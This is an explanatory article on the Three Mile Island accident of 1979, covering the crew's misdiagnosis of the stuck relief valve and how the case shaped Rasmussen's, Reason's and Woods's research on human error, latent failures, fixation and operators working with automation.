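# How the Three Mile Island accident shaped research on human error and automation

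## What the operators saw, and why researchers took notice

The Three Mile Island accident was a partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. It remains the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. A relief valve opened to let off excess pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out for two hours and 22 minutes. The operators believed the valve had closed. They also believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it.

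The crew were trained and licensed, and much of what they did that morning followed from their training. This is largely why psychologists and engineers have kept returning to the case, which drew attention to how skilled people make errors and what work is left for people when machines do most of the controlling. Four researchers did much to shape thinking on these subjects. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, and James Reason, a British psychologist, classified errors. David Woods, an American researcher, studied how operators think during emergencies, and Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, asked what automation leaves for people to do.

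Some of the researchers' ideas, and the field they drew on, are older than the accident. Human factors, the applied study of people in relation to machines, dates from the Second World War, when pilots could not safely fly some high-performance aircraft until designers rebuilt the cockpits to suit the pilots. An account of the accident's influence therefore has to distinguish the research it started from existing work that it only made urgent.

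### The first eight minutes

A reactor of the Three Mile Island type heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. This water circulates in a loop between the core and the steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer is connected to the loop and holds water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. Operators use the cushion to control the pressure of the whole loop. The relief valve sits on top of this tank.

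At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A small amount of water had probably leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked some of the feedwater system's valves, as had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor's water, no longer losing its heat, grew hotter and expanded, and at 2,255 pounds per square inch the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent of the previous heat, enough to damage the core if water stopped carrying it away.

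So far the plant had behaved as its designers intended. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explained later in 1979 that the light tracked the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The light dated from the plant's startup tests, when the same valve had stuck open once before.

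Four men had to deal with this: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the shift foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes. The panel could not filter out the trivial ones, so the few that mattered were mixed in with the rest. Faust told investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

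A second fault took up some of the crew's attention. Emergency pumps had started automatically to supply the steam generators, and an operator saw that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the emergency lines was blocking the water, and he did not see the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights; nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Faust found the closed valves about eight minutes into the accident and opened them. Investigators concluded that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

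### Why the level rose while the reactor emptied

The crew had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, which is normally a reasonable substitute. If a pipe breaks somewhere else in the loop, both the pressure and the pressurizer level fall as water escapes. Training and procedures had prepared operators for that pattern.

When the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, however, steam escapes from the cushion, so there is less holding the water down, and water from the rest of the loop surges up into the tank. The pressure in the loop also drops, which lowers the temperature at which water boils. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam bubbles took up room and pushed water into the pressurizer, much as the liquid in a warm bottle of soda climbs toward the neck when the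 bottle is opened, although there is no more of it than before. The gauge correctly showed the level in the tank, but the tank was filling partly because the reactor was emptying.

Instructors had taught the operators to fear letting the system "go solid", which happens when water fills all of it, including the pressurizer, leaving no steam cushion. Pressure then becomes hard to control, and equipment may be damaged. The instructors had drilled the crew to hold the pressurizer at a set level and keep it from filling, so the crew took a rising level as a sign of too much water.

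Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency core cooling system's high-pressure injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level kept rising. At about 4:05, Frederick shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought "we were soon going to have a solid system." The crew then began draining water from the reactor through a separate line to lower the level.

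The operators could have recognized their mistake by comparing the pressure and temperature readings. Pressure was falling while temperature held steady, which indicates that water is turning to steam. Both readings were displayed, but as the Kemeny Commission pointed out, no instrument combined them. An operator had to notice the relation and work out its meaning while the alarms were still sounding.

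### Two hours of signs

Evidence of a leak kept arriving. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump, the pit that collects water at the bottom of the reactor's containment building. Water from the relief valve had overflowed its drain tank. At 4:15 a safety disc on that tank burst. At about 4:20 instruments outside the core detected more neutrons than normal, a sign of steam where there should have been water. Temperature and pressure inside the building rose, and the crew switched on the coolers and fans. A colleague telephoned to say that the sump held more than six feet of water. Frederick confirmed this on the computer and recommended stopping the sump pumps, because he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. This was a careful decision about where the water might go next, but it left the source unidentified.

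The temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve was the plainest clue that the valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the backup valve, known as the block valve, at 130°F. Recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But the plant had long tolerated a slight leak in the relief valve or one near it, which kept the pipe hot and made its temperature a poor sign of an open valve. Zewe remembered ordinary readings of about 198°F, and some just over 200°F. He attributed the higher readings during the accident to heat left from the valve's brief opening.

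George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45. He had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, and he could not explain it either. Shortly after 5:00, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were moving steam as well as water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and piping, so they followed their training and shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core.

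At 6:22 somebody closed the block valve, which stopped the loss of water. Accounts differ on why. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, remembered asking about the valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and another time that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. That last account, which doesn't imply that anyone had worked out what was wrong, fits what happened next, because nobody restarted full injection to replace the lost water for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, with parts of it at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The injection pumps came back on at about 7:20 and ran for 18 minutes. Four minutes after they restarted, the station manager declared a general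 emergency.

### Operator error, and the case against stopping there

Early public discussion blamed the crew. John Kemeny, the mathematician President Carter chose to lead the official inquiry, recalled in a 1980 article for MIT Technology Review that when the commission first met, four weeks after the accident, everyone was calling it a very simple case of operator error. That summer Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, was showing tourists a film that attributed the accident to "equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures." Time's *Human error is to blame* called this explanation glib and suggested that the film might need editing in view of the regulator's four-month investigation. The utility had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but its list of causes has held up better than the magazine's headline.

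The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. It named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but it denied that this was the fundamental cause. The commissioners found that the operators' training was "greatly deficient" for serious accidents and that operators could read the applicable procedures as instructions to do what the crew did. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping if the block valve was left open. Regulators and designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much, and had neglected small, slow leaks, where operators' actions matter a great deal.

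The most telling evidence comes from an earlier, very similar accident, in which a different crew also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake, but without serious consequences. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same action in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. When different people make the same error in the same situation, the cause is probably something they share, which here was the equipment and what their teachers believed about it. The commission concluded that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable."

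The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the Essex Corporation, a human factors firm in Alexandria, Virginia, examine the accident. Essex inspected the control room and its documents as products and compared the plant's procedures with the best current practice. It wrote that plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age." A December 1979 review by the NRC (1979) lists what the procedures left out. They contained no guidance on overriding emergency injection once it had started automatically. They also did not cover when to stop the circulating pumps if temperature and level were high and pressure was low, or when and how to get water circulating without the pumps. The operators cut back injection at about 4:05 and stopped the circulating pumps at 5:14 and 5:41. Each time, they had no written guidance for their situation and did what their training had taught them.

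Essex blamed design, procedures and training much more than the operators. The NRC reviewers were more guarded, writing that engineering and design, coupled with training, experience and procedures, "may have directly influenced" what the operators did and failed to do. Some caution is fair, because poor displays explain why the crew believed at 4:01 that the valve had closed, but explain less well why nobody questioned that belief at 5:30, when the building was hot and the sump was full. A better-placed light would have prevented this accident, but researchers would still have had to learn how experienced people hold on to a wrong explanation for two hours, which became a separate research problem.

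### Money, simulators and control-room reviews

Before 1979 the NRC had taken little interest in the human factors of control rooms. Afterwards it required every plant operator to review its control room in detail, including the layout, the arrangement and labeling of important controls and displays, the usefulness of the alarms, the recording of information, and the lighting. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980), which Essex wrote for the NRC's Division of Human Factors Safety, set out the review process. Essex finished the manuscript by June 1980, about 15 months after the accident. A review of the investigations by an NRC staff member also covers how utilities selected, trained and licensed operators, and how they organized and managed the people running the plant.

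A National Academies panel that reviewed the field for the NRC in 1988 described the wider response. Utilities improved their training and acquired simulators that matched their own plants. Many crews had previously practiced on a generic simulator. Utilities also rewrote emergency procedures and installed instruments meant to keep working after an accident. To address the problem of the scattered panel of 1979, they added safety parameter display systems, screens that show the few measurements most important to safety in one place. The NRC started a human factors research program with help from the Department of Energy's laboratories. Some utilities hired human factors specialists, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' joint research body, expanded its existing program.

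Human factors research on nuclear plants began before the accident. The National Academies panel cites a human factors review of plant design that the institute sponsored in 1976, three years earlier. Specialists had already found faults in control rooms. The accident gave the industry a reason to act on such criticism and the regulator a reason to require it, although the 1988 panel judged that both had settled too quickly for technical fixes.

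### Columbia Falls, Roskilde and Bellagio

Improving the panels did not require a theory of error, and hardly any theory existed. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was then classifying the errors of highly skilled operators in demanding systems, with funding from American military research programs. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) remarked that there was little work on human error and that little of it was theoretical. Engineers had counted failures for their risk calculations, while psychologists had mostly studied people doing artificial tasks in laboratories. Three meetings in the next few years brought the two groups together.

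The first conference took place in 1980 at Columbia Falls, Maine, where John Senders and Ann Crichton-Harris organized a meeting on human error that became known as the "clambake." In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Johannesen and colleagues date the international discussion of error across disciplines from this meeting and from publications by Norman and Reason that soon followed. They say Three Mile Island was one of the things that greatly raised the visibility of "human error" as a label. They also list earlier work, including a 1947 study by Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, experiments on biased judgment in the 1970s, and the work of risk analysts. Writing as participants 15 years after the accident, they credit it with drawing people to the subject, but not with supplying their ideas.

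In August 1980 a larger group met at Roskilde in Denmark, near the Risø National Laboratory, where Rasmussen worked. The laboratory sponsored the symposium together with NATO's Scientific Affairs Division. The subject was how people detect and diagnose failures in complex systems, which the crew at Three Mile Island had been unable to do 17 months earlier. In *Human Detection and Diagnosis of System Failures*, Rasmussen and Rouse (1981) present the symposium as the continuation of two earlier NATO meetings, one on monitoring and supervisory control at Berchtesgaden in 1976 and one on mental workload at Mati, Greece, in 1977. Their statement of purpose refers to the growing consequences of failures in complex technical systems but does not name the accident.

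The program also suggests that the research community at Roskilde existed before the accident rather than being created by it. The papers that Rasmussen and Rouse collected include one on human error and diagnosis in nuclear power plants, but others cover airline crews, ships' navigation, computer repair and the debugging of programs. Several more deal with training people to find faults in industrial plants. Three Mile Island must have been on the minds of many of the 85 psychologists and engineers who came, and it may well have affected who attended and what they talked about, but the series was already running.

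The third meeting, held at Bellagio in Italy in 1983, was NATO's second conference on the nature and source of human error. It addressed error directly, whereas the Roskilde meeting had approached it through the diagnosis of faults. The resulting book, *Human error* (Senders and Moray, 1991), appeared eight years later. Looking back in 1994, Woods and colleagues found no complete consensus among the participants and warned that attempts to define "error" tended to get bogged down. They also thought the work had so far had remarkably little effect on the industries and regulators whose accidents had prompted much of it.

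## Kinds of error: Rasmussen and Reason

Rasmussen had been studying operators for well over a decade when the Roskilde symposium met. He headed the electronics department at Risø from 1962 to 1987, according to Andersen in *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*. Most of his theory of human performance is older than the Three Mile Island accident. It can look like a response to the accident because its best-known version dates from 1983 and quotes two of the plant's operators.

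### Listening to operators before 1979

*Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) reports that the department's researchers introduced a prototype digital console at a research reactor, watched technicians find faults in electronic equipment, and watched operators run a conventional power plant. They also analyzed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries. By 1969, Rasmussen had written a report on what accident records show about communication between people and machines.

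The field studies shaped the theory most. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) drew on recordings of operators thinking aloud as they started up power stations. The operators said little about how they reached their conclusions. They rarely mentioned a gauge reading, and usually spoke of the state of the plant or the next thing to do. They spelled out their reasoning only when a problem was unfamiliar, and such problems were too rare to give Rasmussen much material.

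Rasmussen and a colleague analyzed 40 recordings of electronics technicians tracking down faults at work. In ordinary workshop conditions, the technicians seldom reasoned about how the particular device functioned. They followed the signal through the circuit and judged each reading quickly and separately. This took little mental effort and usually worked, but they kept doing it even when thinking carefully about what they already knew would have been faster.

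Rasmussen drew the steps of a decision as a ladder. A novice climbs one side by noticing that something needs attention, collecting observations, identifying the state of the plant and weighing the consequences. The novice then comes down the other side by choosing a task, planning a procedure and carrying it out. A skilled operator jumps across, for example from a familiar pattern of readings straight to a procedure. These shortcuts make the operator fast. But Rasmussen wrote that using the normal routines when the plant is behaving abnormally "is bound to lead to difficulties," and three years later the crew at Three Mile Island had this kind of difficulty.

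Rasmussen's three levels of performance appear by name in a 1979 report, though the year alone doesn't show whether he finished it before or after the accident on March 28. But he had published the basic ideas by 1976, when he distinguished fast processes outside conscious control from prescribed "cook book recipes" and from reasoning with a model of the system.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

In skill-based behavior, a person decides to do something practiced, such as turning a control until a needle reaches a mark, and the movements follow without conscious attention. In rule-based behavior, the person applies a stored rule to a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and the person can usually say what it is. Knowledge-based behavior begins when no rule fits. The person has to state a goal, use a mental model of the system to predict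 what different actions would do, and choose one.

A person often works at more than one level at once, and the boundary between skills and rules is blurred. Rasmussen pointed out that the levels correspond to three phases of learning a skill that Paul Fitts, one of the founders of human factors research, had already described.

His more original observation was that the same instrument gives people different kinds of information at different levels. His example was a flow meter on a pipe with a valve. An operator who continuously adjusts the flow to keep the needle on target is using the reading as a signal, a quantity to track. An operator who knows where the needle should rest when the valve is closed, and that the meter needs recalibrating if it rests elsewhere, is using the reading as a sign, a cue for which rule to apply. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, the operator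 may start to reason about what is happening in the pipe and suspect a leak. The reading is then a symbol. The meter is the same in all three cases, so the panel gives the operator no cue to read it differently.

Rasmussen illustrated the difficulty of that last step with testimony to Congress by Frederick and Faust, the two control room operators. Frederick explained that the plant's instruments were designed for accidents the designers had anticipated and could mislead operators in others. He had thought the high pressurizer level meant too much water. "I was interpreting the gage based on the emergency procedure," he said.

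In Rasmussen's terms, Frederick had read the level as a sign that triggered a rule, which was to cut back the water. The rule didn't explain why the level might be high, so it couldn't help him work out that the tank might be filling while the reactor emptied. To do that, he would have had to treat the level as a symbol and ask what could produce a high level and a low pressure together.

Faust's testimony shows why the crew did not give up on rules sooner. Faust said they had considered several procedures and "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by." When none of them matched, the crew took this to mean that they had not yet found the right one, not that they needed a different kind of thinking. The NRC's review later confirmed that no such procedure existed.

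Both men explained themselves after the event, while much of the country blamed them, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a recording made at the time. But Rasmussen's theory implies that people can report the rules they use, and the gaps in the written procedures support Faust's account. Kunder, the superintendent, poses a harder problem for the theory, because he noticed that the level and the pressure did not fit together but still could not explain it. Moving to knowledge-based reasoning helps only if the person's model of the plant is good enough. Rasmussen acknowledged in 1983 that reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and how people move between the theory's levels, were especially hard to model.

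The accident greatly enlarged the audience for this work. From 1979 to 1981 Rasmussen chaired a group of experts on human error for the OECD's nuclear safety committee. He and researchers from France and the European Community produced a common format for reporting incidents. Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues intended the format to help improve working conditions and estimate error rates (*Classification System for Reporting Events Involving Human Malfunctions*). In *Notes on human performance analysis*, Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) planned to combine such reports with interviews after incidents and observations in training and research simulators. Simulators were particularly useful because researchers could choose the fault in advance and be ready to record how operators dealt with it.

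The theory also reached American regulators. Hanauer (1982), who worked for the NRC, reprinted Rasmussen's diagram of the three levels in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* and wrote that its relevance to running nuclear plants was generally accepted. He matched each level to a way of preparing operators. Simulator practice and memorized emergency actions support the skill-based level, and written procedures support the rule-based level. For the knowledge-based level, operators need to understand the plant's physical processes. The Three Mile Island crew needed this understanding most, and by Hanauer's standard it was the weakest part of their preparation.

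### Slips, mistakes and Reason's three types

Rasmussen's levels describe how people perform, whether or not they succeed. In August 1980, Norman proposed a simple way to divide errors into mistakes, in which the intention is wrong, and slips, in which the intention is right but the action departs from it. He suspected that slips become more likely as people grow more skilled, but he thought that when skilled people lack information about their situation, almost all of their errors would be mistakes.

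This fits the accident well. When the crew cut back the emergency pumps, they did what they intended to do, but on a wrong diagnosis. Norman used the episode to illustrate the influence of social pressure instead, writing that the operators cared more about preventing damage to equipment than about safety. That is probably unfair, because they believed the reactor had plenty of water and so had no reason to think they were choosing between equipment and safety.

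Reason also classified errors by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, he asks first whether the actions went as planned, and then whether the plan achieved its goal. He separates slips from lapses, which are failures of memory such as forgetting a step. Mistakes are usually harder to catch. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason explains that a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because people often cannot tell what the ideal plan would have been.

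Three Mile Island was one of the cases that made two categories, slips and mistakes, look insufficient. JoHo's *skill based rule based and knowledge based performances chapter 3*, a student summary of Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, recounts his discussion of the relief valve. The crew's belief that the valve had closed was a mistake, because they had misjudged the state of the plant. But they had accepted the usual meaning of a panel light almost automatically, which is closer to how slips happen. Reason used Rasmussen's levels to divide mistakes in two, giving him three types of error: skill-based slips (including lapses), rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes.

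In his medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

Rule-based mistakes include applying a good rule in the wrong situation, applying a bad rule, and failing to apply a good one. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's 1990 list of why people misapply good rules. The list includes "first exceptions", the first times a reliable rule fails, and "rule strength", the tendency to reuse a rule that has often worked before. Both describe the crew's trust in the pressurizer level.

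### Sorting the errors of March 28

Hanauer listed eight human errors in the accident, three of them made before it began, but did not sort them by psychological type. Five of the eight show that Reason's types work well on a real case.

| Error | Likely type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody left the valves on both emergency feedwater lines closed before the accident | Lapse | The person probably meant to reopen them and forgot, but nobody has established this |
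| The crew took eight minutes to find the closed valves | Slip, at first | An operator checked that the pumps were running and missed a visible warning light |
| The crew cut back the emergency injection | Rule-based mistake | They applied a rule about overfilling to a reactor that was losing water |
| The crew did not recognize that water in the reactor was boiling | Knowledge-based mistake | They had to combine pressure and temperature readings and work out what they meant |
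| The crew took more than two hours to recognize that the relief valve was open | No single type | The reasons for the error changed as the morning went on |

The last case fits Reason's types badly. At 4:01 the crew believed the valve was closed because they were following a rule that a dark light means a closed valve. It is hard to say whether they misapplied a good rule or applied a bad one, because the light had never shown the valve's position. The light matters much less later in the morning, when the crew explained each new sign separately or not at all. The types apply most naturally to a single act or decision, but a two-hour delay contains many decisions and many moments when nobody reconsidered an earlier one.

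The classification is still useful because different types of error need different remedies. Hanauer recommended improvements at the level where the error occurred. A clearer panel would have helped the operator who missed the light. It would have done less to prevent the decision to cut back injection, and more practice at keeping the pressurizer from filling would have made that decision even more likely. Operators needed a rule for recognizing when the usual one did not apply, or a display that made boiling obvious.

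Hanauer's list also includes an error, whatever its type, that nobody in the control room made that morning. The utility had kept the plant running despite the leak that made the hot pipe easy to dismiss.

### Latent failures

Reason called weaknesses of this kind latent failures. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) contrasted them with active failures, which have immediate effects and usually come from people at the controls. Latent failures come mostly from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. They do no harm until they combine with a local event, such as a fault or an operator's error. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in the body but cause no illness until something else weakens it.

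Reason described how an accident can begin with senior people making a decision that turns out badly. The decision leads departments such as training and maintenance to provide poor instruction or equipment. These problems create what he called preconditions, such as a crew that misunderstands a hazard, and in those conditions somebody does something unsafe. Usually a safeguard prevents harm, and an accident happens only when gaps in all the safeguards line up.

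The accident at Three Mile Island followed this sequence closely. The bad decision was to prepare for large pipe breaks and neglect small leaks. The crew learned it through their training and procedures as a rule that was dangerous in this situation. When the relief valve stuck open, they cut back the injection pumps, disabling the safeguard that would have protected the core. Reason observed that operators often disable safeguards to pursue goals that seem sensible at the time.

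Reason's theory owes less to Three Mile Island than its close fit with the accident suggests. The accident is among the cases in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of *Human Error*, along with Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In the same chapter, Reason cited a 1984 work by Rasmussen and Pedersen for the distinction between active and latent errors. In his 1990 paper, he credited the inquiries into the Zeebrugge capsizing and a fire at King's Cross station in London with dramatically reversing the usual focus on front-line staff. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same argument in 1979, without his terms.

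Reason also cited figures from the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute classed 52 percent of the causes as human performance problems. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the total, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions.

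Failures to follow procedures made up 16 percent of the human performance problems, or about 8 percent of all the causes. Reason seems to have counted these as the operators' share and assigned categories such as lack of knowledge or training to the organization. That is defensible, but someone who held operators responsible for what they didn't know would get a much larger number from the same reports.

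### Where to stop looking for causes

The figures depend on how far back the analyst goes, and Rasmussen argued that the same is true of any account of an accident. An investigator works backward from the damage, and each cause has causes of its own, so the chain of events does not determine where the search should end. In practice, investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar that explains the outcome and that they know how to fix, and they call that the cause.

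The chain of causes at Three Mile Island runs back from the damaged core to the reduced injection of cooling water, then to the crew's training, and then to what designers and regulators thought worth preparing for. Time's headline traced the accident only as far as the operators, while the Kemeny Commission continued to the institutions behind them. Both accounts were based on real events. The commission's choice was better for preventing accidents, because replacing four men would have left other crews with the same rule. An investigator deciding whether an operator should keep his license might reasonably stop earlier.

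The same argument creates a problem for Reason. Every large plant has leaking valves, outdated procedures and unanswered memos. Investigators who keep looking for a latent failure will always find one, and its presence will not explain the accident. Reason recognized this problem and called the terms of his pathogen comparison "unacceptably vague". He wrote that the comparison would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. Researchers would need to find general indicators of a system's health and show that these were connected to accidents across many kinds of system.

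Three Mile Island gives him some support here. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer had identified the central problem beforehand, and the plant's staff knew about the leaking valve. But these warnings stand out because an accident followed. To judge how well such warnings predict accidents, one would also have to count similar warnings at plants that had no accident.

Reason thought organizations could start by collecting better information. Most already recorded accidents and injuries, and some could also audit unsafe acts. He found that few had channels for reporting latent failures to managers before an accident.

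## How operators come to hold a wrong picture: Woods

Reason's error types suit single acts and decisions, but the crew at Three Mile Island failed for more than two hours to find the open relief valve. Woods studied this kind of prolonged failure, and of the four researchers he has the most direct link to the accident. He worked at the Pittsburgh research center of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, and later at Ohio State University. According to Woods and colleagues, by 1994 he had been studying people and machines at work for 15 years, so he began around the time of the accident. Nuclear control rooms were among his main subjects.

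### Watching crews in simulators

In the year after the accident, researchers watched operators deal with faults in a full-scale training simulator. Woods and Hollnagel recall in *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work* that one operator would move to the reactor's displays and controls, and the observers could not tell how he knew to check there. When asked what prompted the move, the operators gave only vague, general answers. Rasmussen had met the same difficulty when he recorded operators thinking aloud. Skilled people respond to cues they cannot name, so a researcher who only interviews them will miss part of what they do, and a designer who asks them what they need on a new panel may miss it too.

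Simulators also let researchers see what happened after a wrong diagnosis. In 1987 Woods and two co-authors pooled the results of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. They found that when a crew misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members with a fresh point of view.

A wrong diagnosis is harder for operators to notice than a slip, because every action that follows from it looks correct to them. Woods and colleagues compare it to a common-mode failure, the engineering term for one fault that disables several safeguards together. At Three Mile Island, the crew believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps and also drained water through another line.

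The way the leak ended gives some support to the finding about fresh eyes. In two of the three accounts of why somebody closed the block valve at 6:22, the idea came from a newcomer, either a supervisor arriving for the next shift or the Babcock & Wilcox representative on the telephone. But Kunder was also a newcomer when he came in at about 4:45, and he was as puzzled as everyone else. Even without the crew's earlier conclusions, a newcomer still needs to know what could produce the readings.

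### Fixation

Woods calls the crew's trouble fixation, a failure to revise a diagnosis as contrary evidence arrives. The first diagnosis is usually reasonable, given what people know at the time. Woods and colleagues call a case fixation only if the wrong view persists and the people holding it had opportunities to revise it. These conditions distinguish fixation from a simple lack of knowledge.

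The relief valve case meets both conditions. At 4:01 the dark light gave the crew good reason to think the valve had closed. Over the next hour they had several signs that it was still open: the hot pipe, the burst disc on the drain tank, the flooded sump and the rising temperature in the building. Zewe had an explanation for the hot pipe, and Frederick acted on the water in the sump without tracing it to the valve.

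Woods and the psychologist Véronique De Keyser described three forms of fixation. Some people try one idea after another but never the right one, some repeat a single approach that isn't working, and some explain away the signs that anything is wrong. The crew showed the first and third forms. They knew they were in trouble and went through several procedures looking for one that fitted, but they explained away the signs of a problem with the valve.

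The order in which the evidence came partly explains the operators' wrong picture. Paul Johnson and his colleagues studied what they called garden-path problems, in which early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer and later, usually weaker cues point to the right one. At Three Mile Island, the light and the rising pressurizer level came first. The hot pipe might have ended the fixation, but the long-tolerated leak, a latent failure, had made it a weaker clue.

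The crew should not necessarily have rethought everything at each new sign, because operators who do that never form a coherent picture of the plant, and some signals are false. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that researchers had largely not studied how people manage this conflict between keeping an assessment and revising it. They suggested that, in principle, it could help to add a team member with a different background, have someone argue against the prevailing view, or give operators better displays of what the process is doing.

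One of their hospital cases closely resembles the accident. During heart surgery, a machine was meant to control the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. Someone had assembled it so that the drug ran freely once a valve in the tubing was open. The machine detected flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so its alarm indicated that nothing was flowing. The patient's blood pressure fell and a doctor switched the machine off, but the drug kept running. When the doctors searched for the cause, they saw that the machine was off and looked elsewhere.

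The doctors kept the patient from harm by raising the blood pressure with other drugs while they were still wrong about why it was low. The crew at Three Mile Island could similarly have protected the core without finding the leak by leaving the emergency pumps running, which would have given them more time to work out what was wrong.

### Does a good procedure remove the need to diagnose?

By the early 1990s, emergency procedures worked partly on this principle. They gave crews step-by-step instructions for maintaining the plant's critical safety functions, including which readings to check, how to interpret them and what to do. If such procedures cover every emergency, a crew only needs to follow them, and a wrong picture of the plant matters much less.

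Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested this idea for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). Emilie Roth had worked with Woods on a computer simulation of how operators reason, so the study was not independent of his ideas. The researchers designed two difficult emergencies and ran a different variant of each at each of two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant faced each emergency during their regular retraining. The researchers videotaped the crews and analyzed 38 performances.

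In the first emergency, water leaked from the reactor's loop into a connected cooling system. In one variant, the procedure included a step for finding and isolating the leak but gave no method. In the other, a suitable procedure existed, but the crews could not always reach it by following the instructions for moving between procedures. Most crews looked for the leak themselves, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts, while trying to keep up with the official steps.

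The second emergency had much in common with the accident of March 28, 1979. The steam generators lost their water supply, and a relief valve on the pressurizer leaked. The procedures gave no guidance on finding the leak. It was hard to spot because the crews' efforts to restore cooling also affected the readings on the reactor side, and the crews had to notice that the cooling could not account for all of the change. Most did, but in one variant two crews at first attributed the symptoms to the cooling and, while the valve was still leaking, decided not to start a safety system by hand.

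The same variant shows why following the instructions strictly would not have been a safe alternative. After the crews restored water to the steam generators, the instructions sent them back to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have undone that work. Most crews recognized this and skipped those steps.

In every scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10 percent of the crews, had difficulty identifying the problem and dealing with it. The researchers had chosen situations that would strain the crews, so this figure does not estimate how often crews would fail in real emergencies. But fifteen years after the accident, with much better procedures, experienced crews still had to work out for themselves what was happening, and some still got it wrong. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced the need for diagnosis without eliminating it.

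### People and machines as one system

If a crew's success depends on its instruments and procedures as well as its own reasoning, studying the crew alone explains only part of what happens. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel, who had worked with Rasmussen on analyzing incidents, and Woods proposed that researchers study people and machines together, an approach they called cognitive systems engineering. The idea draws on European research on people and machines from the decade before the accident, so it did not come entirely from Three Mile Island.

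The unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that together perceive, decide and act. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods gave a practical reason for studying them together. As automatic controls took over manual work, people's work shifted toward monitoring, planning and managing faults, and computers were beginning to take on some of the decisions. It therefore made less sense to design the machine first and then ask whether a person could operate it.

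An investigator who examines the parts one at a time finds a valve that stuck, an indicator light that worked as designed and operators who drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the accident looks like one mechanical fault and one human error. Examining the parts together raises the question of how the control room as a whole could have detected that the valve had not closed. Neither the equipment nor the crew's routine included a dependable comparison between the command sent to the valve and what the valve had done.

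Woods and colleagues use "observability" to mean how easily people can see what a process is doing, including any mismatch between its expected and actual state. Poor observability matters most after something has gone wrong, because people cannot correct an error they cannot notice. Woods and colleagues argue that designers should put as much effort into helping people detect and recover from errors as into preventing them.

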